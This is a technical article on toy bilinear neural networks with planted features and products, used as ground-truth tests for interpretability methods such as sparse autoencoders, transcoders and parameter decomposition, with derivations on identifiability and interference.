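# Toy models with planted bilinear features as tests of dictionary learning methods

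## Background: features, MLP layers and the methods under test

A planted bilinear model is a small synthetic neural network for which an experimenter has chosen in advance what it represents and what it computes. Its only nonlinear step is to multiply the strengths of chosen pairs of input properties, and it passes each product to an output. Such models can be used to test methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Two of these methods, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, describe a network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list, or dictionary. A third, parameter decomposition, splits up the network's weights instead. All three aim to find the parts that a network uses, and on a planted model an experimenter can check their results against what was planted.

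### What an MLP layer does

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector for each one, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer updates this vector twice. An attention sublayer brings in information from other tokens, and then an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out the update in two steps, which in simplified notation are

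$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \text{attention}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, according to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023). These layers build new properties out of existing ones. For example, if the vector at some token encodes that the word is "bank" and that the text concerns rivers, an MLP layer can combine the two into "riverbank". A purely linear layer could only add the two contributions, so its output would also respond partially to a financial bank.

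### Features, and why single neurons are hard to read

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activation space, the space of the vectors it computes on the way to an output. Researchers have not agreed on a much stricter definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates: any function of the input, a property that people can understand, and a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. In a planted model, the experimenter chooses the features, so this disagreement does not arise.

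If feature $i$ has strength $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, the activation vector is the sum $x = \sum_i f_i d_i$. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network in superposition uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Because the directions overlap, a reading along one also picks up a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it. This interference is tolerable when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

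The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with a small example. Three feature directions of length one lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active at strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. But if all three features are active at the same strength, their vectors sum to zero, which is the same result as when no features are active.

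A neuron is a single coordinate of a layer's hidden vector. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features cannot each have their own neuron. A single neuron then responds to several unrelated properties, which makes it polysemantic, and a single property affects many neurons. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a layer uses superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees away from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions are still perpendicular. An analyst needs the feature directions, which studying neurons one at a time does not reveal.

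### ReLU, gated and bilinear layers

The original transformer's MLP applies one matrix, sets the negative entries of the result to zero and applies a second matrix. Without the constant bias terms,

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{ReLU}}(x) = P\,\text{ReLU}(Wx).$$

A gated MLP computes two linear maps of the input, passes one of them through an activation function $\sigma$, and multiplies the two results entry by entry, an operation written $\odot$:

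$$\text{MLP}_{\text{gated}}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big).$$

The variants GeGLU and SwiGLU use GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU, for $\sigma$. SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted gated layer according to *Prox* (2026), a paper on sparse activity in MLP layers, and the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models all use it. A bilinear layer is a gated MLP without the activation function:

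$$\text{MLP}_{\text{bilinear}}(x) = P\big((Wx) \odot (Vx)\big).$$

Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer is a product of two weighted sums of the inputs, which expands to $\sum_{j,k} w_{aj} v_{ak} x_j x_k$ for unit $a$. Every output is therefore a sum of pairwise products of inputs, with coefficients that can be computed directly from the weights. For one output direction, these coefficients form its interaction matrix. A ReLU layer has no such formula. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes it as dividing the input space into regions and applying a different linear map in each.

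Sharkey attributes the difference between ReLU and bilinear layers to a "modifier" that depends on the input. Before its output matrix, each layer computes a linear map of the input times this modifier. In a ReLU layer, the modifier is 1 for units that are on and 0 for those that are off, and in general the only way to find it is to run the layer. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is itself a linear function of the input, so an analyst can trace it back to input features without running the layer.

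A bilinear unit multiplies two readings as a SwiGLU unit does, but it lacks the gate that shuts a SwiGLU unit off. The Swish function is $z$ times $s(z)$, where $s$ is the logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a SwiGLU unit is exactly a bilinear unit multiplied by $s(v_a \cdot x)$. When the gate reading $v_a \cdot x$ is large and positive, this factor is close to 1 and the two units nearly agree. When the reading is large and negative, the SwiGLU unit's output is close to 0, while the bilinear unit still multiplies its two readings and gives a positive output if both are negative.

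Removing that factor makes language modelling only slightly worse, at least at modest scale. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, trained versions of the T5 language model with different MLP layers but equal parameter counts and computation. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better, was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.648 for the bilinear layer and 1.636 for SwiGLU. The bilinear layer therefore achieved about 70 percent of SwiGLU's improvement over ReLU. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found that bilinear layers matched the gated alternative at equal training time and did marginally worse on equal data. Sharkey cautioned in 2023 that, to his knowledge, no one had yet determined whether the layer stays competitive at larger scales.

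### What each method takes in and returns

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes activation vectors, which the researcher collects at one place in a network while it processes many inputs. The SAE is itself a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vectors. For an activation vector $a$ it computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

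and in the standard version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing $a$. The second penalizes the sum of the magnitudes of the hidden activations, which pushes most of them to zero. TopK variants drop this term and keep only the largest few activations. Each hidden unit, called a latent, reads from one direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and writes to another (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). The write directions are the SAE's estimates of the feature directions. An SAE receives no information about the network's weights or how the network produced $a$. Its latents can match features, but its output doesn't show which features the network multiplied to make them.

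A transcoder takes pairs of vectors: the input $x$ to an MLP layer and the layer's output for it. Dunefsky and colleagues give it the same form as an SAE, with latent activations $z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$ and output $\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$, and change only the target of the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1.$$

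A transcoder latent reads from the layer's input space and writes to its output space, so it represents a hypothesis that the layer adds a particular output pattern when a particular input pattern is present. This form fits a bilinear layer imperfectly, because a latent computes one linear function of the input and sets negative values to zero, while a bilinear unit multiplies two linear functions. If two features only take the values 0 and 1, then $\text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$ equals their product and one latent is enough. If the features vary in strength, no single ReLU latent can match the product.

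The cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to all the MLP layers of a network at once. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a latent reads the running vector at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction for layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'},$$

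where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the latent activations at layer $\ell'$. Training minimises the squared error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty that levels off as a latent grows more active. In a network with a single MLP layer the sum has one term and the method reduces to a transcoder for that layer, so only planted models with two or more layers can test what is distinctive about it.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights and a sample of inputs. The attribution-based version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) writes the network's whole parameter vector as a sum of components, $\theta^* = \sum_c P_c$, with the aim that only a few are needed to produce the network's output on any one input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most, runs the network again with only those, and trains them to reproduce the original output. A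 further penalty keeps each component simple.

Later versions changed both the components and the test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and its successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), split each weight matrix into rank-one components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition. The components that an input needs must also suffice no matter which of the others are removed, wholly or partly. The 2025 method checks this with random partial removals, and the 2026 method searches for the removals that do the most damage. Both methods produce a list of components and a record of which ones the network needs for each input. Since the components are parts of the original weights, a decomposed bilinear layer is still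 bilinear.

### Why experimenters plant the answer

None of these training losses measures whether a method has found the right parts. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "golden retriever" along two perpendicular directions of length one, and the second feature is only ever active together with the first. A dictionary with the two true directions represents a retriever with two latents at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. If a merged "dog and golden retriever" direction, also of length one, replaces the "golden retriever" direction, the dictionary needs only one latent at strength √2 to represent a retriever, for a penalty of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so the SAE loss is lower for the dictionary with the merged direction, even though it doesn't match the network's features.

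In a real language model, nobody could catch the mistake by checking against the true features, because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso stress, nobody knows what they are. Researchers rely instead on indirect evidence, such as whether a verbal description predicts when a latent is active, or whether an edit along its direction changes the output. Shi and colleagues observe that these tests support claims of different strength, since the network need not use a feature that people can describe well. Real networks may not even have a ground truth to check against. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that one must first accept, philosophically, that networks outside the toy setting have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

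Planting structure in a toy model gives the experimenter a known answer to check a method against. Testing an SAE requires only planted activations, which the experimenter makes by drawing a set of feature directions, sampling sparse strengths for them and summing the scaled directions. Testing a transcoder also requires a known map from inputs to outputs, and testing a parameter decomposition also requires known weights that carry out that map. A planted bilinear network can provide all of these because it has planted features, planted interactions (chosen pairs of features whose products drive chosen output features) and weights that implement them. The experimenter can then score recovery, the agreement between what a method finds and what was planted, separately from reconstruction accuracy.

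Failure on a toy model is stronger evidence than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their synthetic benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails where its assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a language model. Success shows only that a method works on data from that generator, and the features of a trained network may have quite different statistics.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition on the same planted bilinear network, so the evidence has to come from similar experiments. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso test SAEs on planted activations, and *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does the same for several sparse dictionary methods. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model that computes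 known Boolean functions. Work on parameter decomposition has its own toy networks with known mechanisms. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an SAE and a transcoder on a trained language model whose architecture exposes the vectors that each MLP layer adds up. The relevance of each experiment to planted products depends on how closely its setup resembles them. Planted activations involve no computation, Boolean functions leave out graded strengths, and the units of a trained language model are known but were learned in training rather than chosen by an experimenter.

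## A layer with planted products, and what can be recovered from it

### Building the layer

To build a planted bilinear layer, an experimenter starts from planted activations. With strengths $a_i$, most of them zero, and feature directions $d_i$ of length one, each input is

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i = Da,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions. The experimenter then chooses the planted interactions as a list of triples $(i, j, k)$. Each triple means that the product of features $i$ and $j$ should appear in the output along a direction $u_k$. The layer needs one hidden unit per triple. That unit's row of $W$ is $d_i$, its row of $V$ is $d_j$, and its column of the output matrix $P$ is $u_k$, so the layer computes

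$$y = \sum_{(i,j,k)} (d_i \cdot x)(d_j \cdot x)\, u_k.$$

When the feature directions are perpendicular, $d_i \cdot x$ equals $a_i$ and each term is $a_i a_j u_k$. For example, if the triples are (1, 2, 1) and (3, 4, 2) and the input has strengths 2, 0.5, 1 and 0, the layer writes 2 × 0.5 = 1 along $u_1$ and nothing along $u_2$, because feature 4 is absent.

The unsigned note *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers* describes a closely related model. It starts from the same sum of sparse features but assigns an output vector to every pair of features, including each feature paired with itself. If strengths are always 0 or 1, the product of two features is their logical AND, and a feature times itself is the same feature. With graded strengths, a feature times itself is its square, so the layer cannot pass a single feature through unchanged. Biases remove this restriction because, as Pearce and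 colleagues show, expanding $(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c)$ gives terms linear in $x$ and a constant in addition to the usual products. The examples below have no biases, but an analyst can include them by appending a constant 1 to the input.

### The interaction matrix and the bilinear tensor

With the output matrix included, the pairwise expansion from the previous section becomes

$$y_c = \sum_{s,t} B_{cst}\, x_s x_t, \qquad B_{cst} = \sum_r P_{cr} W_{rs} V_{rt},$$

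where $r$ runs over the hidden units. The three-way array $B$ is the bilinear tensor, with one axis for the output and two for the input. To study a single output direction $u$, an analyst adds up the slices of $B$ with the entries of $u$ as weights. The result is a square matrix, the interaction matrix for $u$:

$$Q_u = \sum_r (u \cdot p_r)\, w_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad u \cdot y = x^{\top} Q_u\, x.$$

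Here $w_r$ and $v_r$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ for unit $r$, and $p_r$ is its column of $P$.

Sharkey used the tensor form in his 2023 note to show how output features arise from input features. Substituting $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$ gives

$$y = \sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, B(d_i, d_j),$$

where $B(d_i, d_j)$ is the output vector that the layer's weights attach to the pair. What a pair contributes does not depend on which other features are active, so an analyst can study the pairs one at a time and add the results. In a ReLU layer, the contribution of one feature can depend on all the other active features at once. Sharkey hoped that researchers could therefore understand a very large number of output features through the much smaller number of input features that build them.

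Different interaction matrices can describe the same output. Since $x$ appears on both sides of $Q$, only the sum $Q_{st} + Q_{ts}$ affects the result for two different coordinates $s$ and $t$. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ -2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

all give $x_1 x_2$. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, $\tfrac12(Q + Q^{\top})$, and an antisymmetric part, $A = \tfrac12(Q - Q^{\top})$. Because $A^{\top} = -A$, the number $x^{\top} A x$ equals its own negative and must be zero. Analysts therefore discard $A$ and keep the symmetric part. No further redundancy remains in the tensor after this step. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point to a one-to-one correspondence between symmetric tensors and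 polynomials, from which it follows that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised tensors are equal.

An analyst who knows the feature directions can rewrite the interaction matrix in terms of features. For one output direction, the change of basis that Pearce and colleagues use reduces to

$$\tilde Q = D^{\top} Q D, \qquad u \cdot y = a^{\top} \tilde Q\, a.$$

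If the planted features are perpendicular and one triple $(i, j, k)$ writes to this output, $\tilde Q$ has 1/2 in positions $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$ and zeros elsewhere, so its nonzero entries show which features the layer multiplies. If the output directions overlap, choosing $u = u_k$ also picks up products written to other outputs. As long as the output directions are linearly independent, the analyst can avoid this by choosing a $u$ perpendicular to all of them except $u_k$.

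### One product, two eigenvectors

An analyst who does not know $D$ can still decompose the interaction matrix. Eigendecomposition writes a symmetric matrix as $Q = \sum_m \lambda_m q_m q_m^{\top}$, where the eigenvectors $q_m$ are perpendicular and have length one. The output is then a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_m \lambda_m (q_m \cdot x)^2$. A later section describes experiments in which Pearce and colleagues apply this decomposition to trained networks. The decomposition can miss structure in a planted product.

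Let features 1 and 2 lie along the coordinate axes $e_1$ and $e_2$, and let the layer compute $x_1 x_2$. The symmetric interaction matrix is

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $Q$ by $(1, 1)$ gives $\tfrac12(1, 1)$, and multiplying it by $(1, -1)$ gives $-\tfrac12(1, -1)$. The eigenvalues are therefore +1/2 and −1/2, with eigenvectors $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$, and

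$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

This identity holds for every input, so the decomposition is exact. But the cosine similarity between either planted feature and its nearest eigenvector is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71, so an experimenter who scores recovery by cosine similarity would penalize an exact decomposition.

The mismatch persists when the planted directions overlap. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ have cosine $c$, the eigenvectors point along $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 - d_2$, with eigenvalues $(1 + c)/2$ and $-(1 - c)/2$. At $c = 0.6$, the nearest eigenvector has cosine 0.89 with each planted direction. An eigenvector matches both planted directions exactly only when they coincide up to sign, in which case the layer squares one feature.

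The planted directions can still be computed from the eigenvectors. A difference of two squares factorises, so an analyst can form

$$\sqrt{\lambda_+}\, q_+ + \sqrt{|\lambda_-|}\, q_- \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\lambda_+}\, q_+ - \sqrt{|\lambda_-|}\, q_-,$$

which here are exactly $e_1$ and $e_2$. Apart from order and scale, no other two linear functions have the same product. An isolated planted product is therefore recoverable from the weights, provided the analyst looks for a product and does not treat each eigenvector as a feature. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, warned of the general problem: since the eigenvectors of one matrix are all perpendicular, a feature can end up split among several of them.

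### Two products on one output

Recovery becomes harder when several products share an output. Suppose the layer computes $x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$ along a single direction. The interaction matrix has two blocks like the one above, so the eigenvalues +1/2 and −1/2 each occur twice. One pair of eigenvectors for +1/2 is $(1, 1, 0, 0)/\sqrt2$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)/\sqrt2$, which keeps the two products apart. But any linear combination of the two is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the matrix alone does not determine which pair to choose. For instance, $(1, 1, 1, 1)/2$ is also an eigenvector for +1/2, but it mixes both products and has cosine 0.5 with each of the four features.

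Giving the products different strengths breaks the tie between eigenvalues without settling which products the layer contains. The function $2x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$ has the four distinct eigenvalues ±1 and ±1/2, so its eigenvectors are unique up to sign. Nevertheless,

$$2x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 = (2x_1 + x_3)\,x_2 + x_3\,(x_4 - x_2),$$

and a layer with two hidden units could implement either side. The eigenvectors are unique only because the method requires them to be perpendicular, a condition that has nothing to do with how the experimenter built the layer. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) makes the same point about matrices in general: a decomposition can be unique only if the matrix has rank one or if one adds strong conditions such as orthogonality.

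The ambiguity disappears when the analyst already knows the feature coordinates, because the coefficient of $x_i x_j$ in a polynomial is unique. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026), in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*, tested this case on networks that multiply learned powers of their hidden values, a relative of bilinear layers. Their target was $x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$, with 20 irrelevant inputs alongside. To measure an interaction, they replaced input $i$, input $j$ and then both with reference values $r_i$ and $r_j$, and computed

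$$\Delta_{ij} = f(x) - f(x^{i \leftarrow r_i}) - f(x^{j \leftarrow r_j}) + f(x^{i,j \leftarrow r_i, r_j}).$$

This quantity is zero if the two inputs contribute to the output only additively. For a bilinear layer with symmetric $Q$, it equals $2Q_{ij}(x_i - r_i)(x_j - r_j)$, so it isolates one entry of the interaction matrix. Li and colleagues recovered the planted pairs in all 15 repetitions, but they supplied the feature coordinates, which an SAE or a transcoder has to find.

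### What the weights leave undetermined

In the layer built above, the planted directions are the rows of $W$ and $V$, and anyone with the weights could read them off. An SAE or a transcoder gains nothing from this, since neither receives the weights. For a method that does start from the weights, the test is informative only if the same function could also have been stored in a different form. Four kinds of change to the weights leave the function of a bilinear layer intact:

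- **Order.** The experimenter can list the hidden units in any order, and can swap the two rows $w_r$ and $v_r$ of any unit.
- **Scale.** Multiplying $w_r$ by $\alpha$ and $v_r$ by $\beta$ has no effect if $p_r$ is divided by $\alpha\beta$. The lengths of the rows therefore carry no information about the features.
- **Sign.** Flipping both $w_r$ and $v_r$ leaves their product unchanged. If strengths are never negative, the data can show which sign is right, but the weights cannot.
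- **Product or squares.** Two units that each square one linear function can replace one unit that multiplies two. Besides the pair of squares from the eigendecomposition, $x_1 x_2$ also equals $(x_1 + x_2/4)^2 - (x_1 - x_2/4)^2$, and infinitely many other pairs work.

An experimenter can correct for differences in order and scale by matching learned units to planted ones and normalising their lengths before scoring. Exchanging a product for squares, however, changes the directions themselves. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) analyse networks whose units raise a linear function to a fixed power. They call a network unique if only reordering and rescaling preserve its function. One of their examples, with three inputs, two squaring units and two outputs, is unique if the output matrix is invertible and the two input rows are linearly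 independent. With a single output, their general condition requires cubes or higher powers. Squares are not enough because $p^2 + q^2$ equals $\left(\frac{p+q}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{p-q}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$, so the sum alone does not determine which two squares were added.

These results don't cover planted products, even when there are many outputs. Rewriting a product as squares gives two units that write along the same output direction with opposite signs. Usevich and colleagues' main guarantees hold for almost all choices of weights, but this arrangement is one of the exceptions. A uniqueness result for planted products therefore has to treat each product as one object.

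### Distinct outputs restore uniqueness

Suppose the layer outputs $x_1 x_2$ along $u_1$ and $x_3 x_4$ along $u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are not parallel. Projecting the output onto different directions gives different mixtures $\alpha x_1 x_2 + \beta x_3 x_4$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both nonzero, the mixture's interaction matrix has rank four, whereas a single product's has rank at most two. The planted products are therefore the only mixtures that are single products, and any two-unit layer that computes this function must contain them.

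Domanov and De Lathauwer (2018), in *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor*, study how to split a tensor into terms that each consist of an output vector and a matrix of some rank $L$. A symmetrised product of two different features is such a term with $L = 2$. A theorem they restate guarantees that the split is unique if no two output vectors are parallel and all the input directions are linearly independent. In the accompanying procedure, the analyst forms two random mixtures $M_1$ and $M_2$ of the interaction matrices and solves $M_1 z = \mu M_2 z$. In the example, if the mixtures weight $x_1 x_2$ by $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the solutions with $\mu = \alpha_1 / \alpha_2$ fill the plane of features 1 and 2. Each planted product appears as a value of $\mu$ that occurs twice, so the analyst does not need to know the number of products in advance.

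Linear independence rules out superposition, but another theorem in the same paper allows it. Let $R$ be the number of products, let $k_A$ be the largest number such that any $k_A$ output vectors are linearly independent, and let $k'$ be the largest number such that any $k'$ pairs of input directions are linearly independent when taken together. For symmetrised products, the decomposition is unique if all $R$ output vectors are linearly independent and

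$$k_A + 2k' \ge 2R + 2.$$

In 100 input dimensions, any 50 pairs of random directions are linearly independent, so $k' = 50$. With $k_A = R$, the condition becomes $R \le 98$. A layer could therefore multiply 98 separate pairs, or 196 features in 100 dimensions, and its function would still determine every planted direction up to order, scale and sign.

That calculation assumes that no feature takes part in two products. If one does, the two pairs are linearly dependent, $k'$ drops to 1 and the condition fails. The planted answer can then cease to be unique. A layer that sends $x_1 x_2$ to $u_1$ and $x_1 x_3$ to $u_2$ computes the same function as one with the products $x_1(x_2 + x_3)$ and $x_1 x_3$:

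$$x_1 x_2\, u_1 + x_1 x_3\, u_2 = x_1 (x_2 + x_3)\, u_1 + x_1 x_3\, (u_2 - u_1).$$

An analyst who knows the planted output directions can factorise the product along each one separately. Otherwise, the analyst cannot tell from the weights whether the layer multiplies feature 1 by feature 2 or by a blend of features 2 and 3. An experimenter can make the answer key unambiguous by either giving each feature a single partner or fixing the output directions in advance.

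Kruskal's theorem, a classical result on three-way arrays, applies to the tensor before symmetrisation. There, each hidden unit contributes one output vector, one row of $W$ and one row of $V$. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest $k$ such that every $k$ of them are linearly independent. In the form that *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives, a decomposition into $r$ terms is unique if the three Kruskal ranks satisfy

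$$2r \le k_a + k_b + k_c - 2.$$

*Kruskal's theorem* (2009) points out that a decomposition into several terms can be unique only if all three ranks are at least 2. Two products that write to the same output direction violate this requirement, because their output vectors are parallel.

The theorem concerns the stored weights, though, and the same function can have several unsymmetrised tensors. In the example with a shared feature, if the experimenter puts feature 1 in $W$ for both units, the two rows of $W$ are parallel and the decomposition is not unique. Moving feature 1 to $V$ for one of the units leaves the layer's function unchanged, but all three ranks are then 2 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness. Parameter decomposition works on the stored weights, so this arbitrary choice between the two branches could make the decomposition easier or harder.

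The theorem also covers only a limited number of hidden units, at most $1.5d - 1$ if the input and output spaces both have dimension $d$. One of the small language models that Pearce and colleagues trained has $d = 512$ and 2,048 hidden units per layer, which is above the limit of 767. Its decomposition may still be unique, because *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes that Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not in general necessary.

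### Sparse data restores it too

The other source of uniqueness is the data. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider activations of the form $x = Da$ with at most $K$ features active at once. They assume that the feature directions are well enough separated for $x$ to determine $a$, and that every set of $K$ features occurs without any others, with strengths that vary enough that no fixed linear relation holds among them. Under these assumptions, $D$ is the only dictionary of its size, up to reordering, that describes the data exactly with at most $K$ active entries per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least $2K$ active entries for some inputs.

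This result can resolve cases that the weights alone do not determine. In the layer that computes $x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4$ on one output, sparse inputs identify the four feature directions, and the change of basis $D^{\top} Q D$ then shows that the layer multiplies feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 3 with feature 4. Recovery can fail when the richness assumption is violated. Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two features that always occur together at the same strength. The golden retriever example from the previous section also violates the assumption, because that feature never occurs without "dog".

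Planted products can violate the assumption in a layer's outputs even when the input features satisfy it. Suppose a layer multiplies feature 1 by feature 2, feature 2 by feature 3, and feature 1 by feature 3, and writes each product to its own output. Whenever the first two products are nonzero, all three features are active, so the third product is nonzero too. Products are also rarer than the features that form them. If two independent features are each active on 5 percent of inputs, their product is nonzero on only 0.25 percent. An SAE trained on the layer's outputs has less informative data than one trained on its inputs.

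Even when the answer is unique, an SAE may not find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists conditions under which sparse codes are recoverable, such as low coherence, which means that no two dictionary directions have a large cosine. According to the paper, it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn meet such conditions, and the usual one-layer encoder may be too simple to compute the right codes even when the dictionary is correct. In a planted model, the experimenter can at least check the coherence of the true dictionary.

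### Interference between overlapping features

So far, the examples with explicit outputs have used perpendicular features. In superposition, each reading $d_i \cdot x$ also contains interference, and the layer multiplies it along with the signal. Let features 1 and 2 be perpendicular and let the layer multiply them. Add a third feature, a distractor that takes part in no planted product, whose direction has cosine 0.1 with both $d_1$ and $d_2$. On an input where feature 1 and the distractor have strength 1 and feature 2 is absent, the planted product is 0, but the layer computes

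$$(1 + 0.1)(0 + 0.1) = 0.11.$$

The change to the feature basis shows where the error comes from:

$$a^{\top} \tilde Q\, a = a_1 a_2 + 0.1\,a_1 a_3 + 0.1\,a_2 a_3 + 0.01\,a_3^2.$$

The experimenter planted one interaction, but the layer computes four. Most of the error occurs when one of the two planted features is active and the distractor is active in place of the other. When the distractor is active alone, the output is only 0.01.

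With only three features, the experimenter could remove the error by choosing different rows for the hidden unit. Subtracting a small multiple of the part of $d_3$ perpendicular to both $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the row for the first reading leaves a row that still reads feature 1 at full strength but no longer responds to the distractor. This correction works whenever the feature directions are linearly independent, but in superposition they are linearly dependent, so some interference must remain.

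A bilinear layer has no threshold to suppress interference between features. Shi and colleagues compare ways of reading two features that share a dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, whereas any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A bilinear unit multiplies two linear readings, so small errors in either pass into the product and add terms that were not planted. A transcoder fitted to such a layer would have to reproduce these terms to reach zero reconstruction error, so one that learned only the planted products would score worse.

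The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$. Suppose $d = 1{,}000$ and five features are active, one of which is half of a planted pair. The reading for its absent partner is off by about 0.07, because all five active features add errors of random sign. If the active member of the pair has strength 1, the false product is also about 0.07. When neither member is active, both readings are small errors and their product is about 0.005.

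Interference also occurs at the output, because the output vectors of different products overlap. In *Computing ANDs in bilinear layers*, where every pair of features has its own output vector, $\ell$ active features produce about $\ell^2$ active pairs. Each adds an error of about $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ to the readout of any other pair. Since the signs are random, the errors partly cancel and their total is about $\ell/\sqrt d$, or 0.16 for five active features and 1,000 dimensions. The note suggests that a trained model could do better than random weights by reducing interference between features that are often active together.

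## What networks learn when trained on planted products

The layers in the previous section had weights chosen by hand. An experimenter can instead train a network to output the planted products, and training may produce weights with less interference. But the experimenter no longer knows how the network computes its outputs.

### Three places to plant the answer

Experimenters can plant ground truth in the activations, the weights or the training target. Planting activations fixes only the features. Setting the weights by hand also fixes every step of the computation, as in the bilinear layers above and the Boolean networks that a later section uses to test transcoders. When experimenters plant only the target, they choose the inputs and correct outputs and let gradient descent find the weights. A low loss then shows that the outputs are close to the planted products, but not that the network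 has a unit, direction or weight component for each product.

Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to reproduce its inputs through a ReLU layer. The task did not require a nonlinearity, and the network computed linearly whenever possible. Without bias terms, for example, a network with enough features approximated a bias by averaging over many of them. The absolute value is a better target because no linear map can compute it, but ReLUs can, as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. Products need a nonlinearity too, but a network can compute or approximate them in several ways.

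### The Universal-AND problem

Most work on networks trained to compute products uses ReLU layers and features that are 0 or 1. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines the Universal-AND problem for such features. At most $s$ of the $m$ inputs are 1 at once, and a linear readout of the hidden layer must give the AND of every pair to within a small error. A layer with one neuron per pair, each computing $\text{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, solves the problem, but it needs 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs, and the number grows with the square of $m$.

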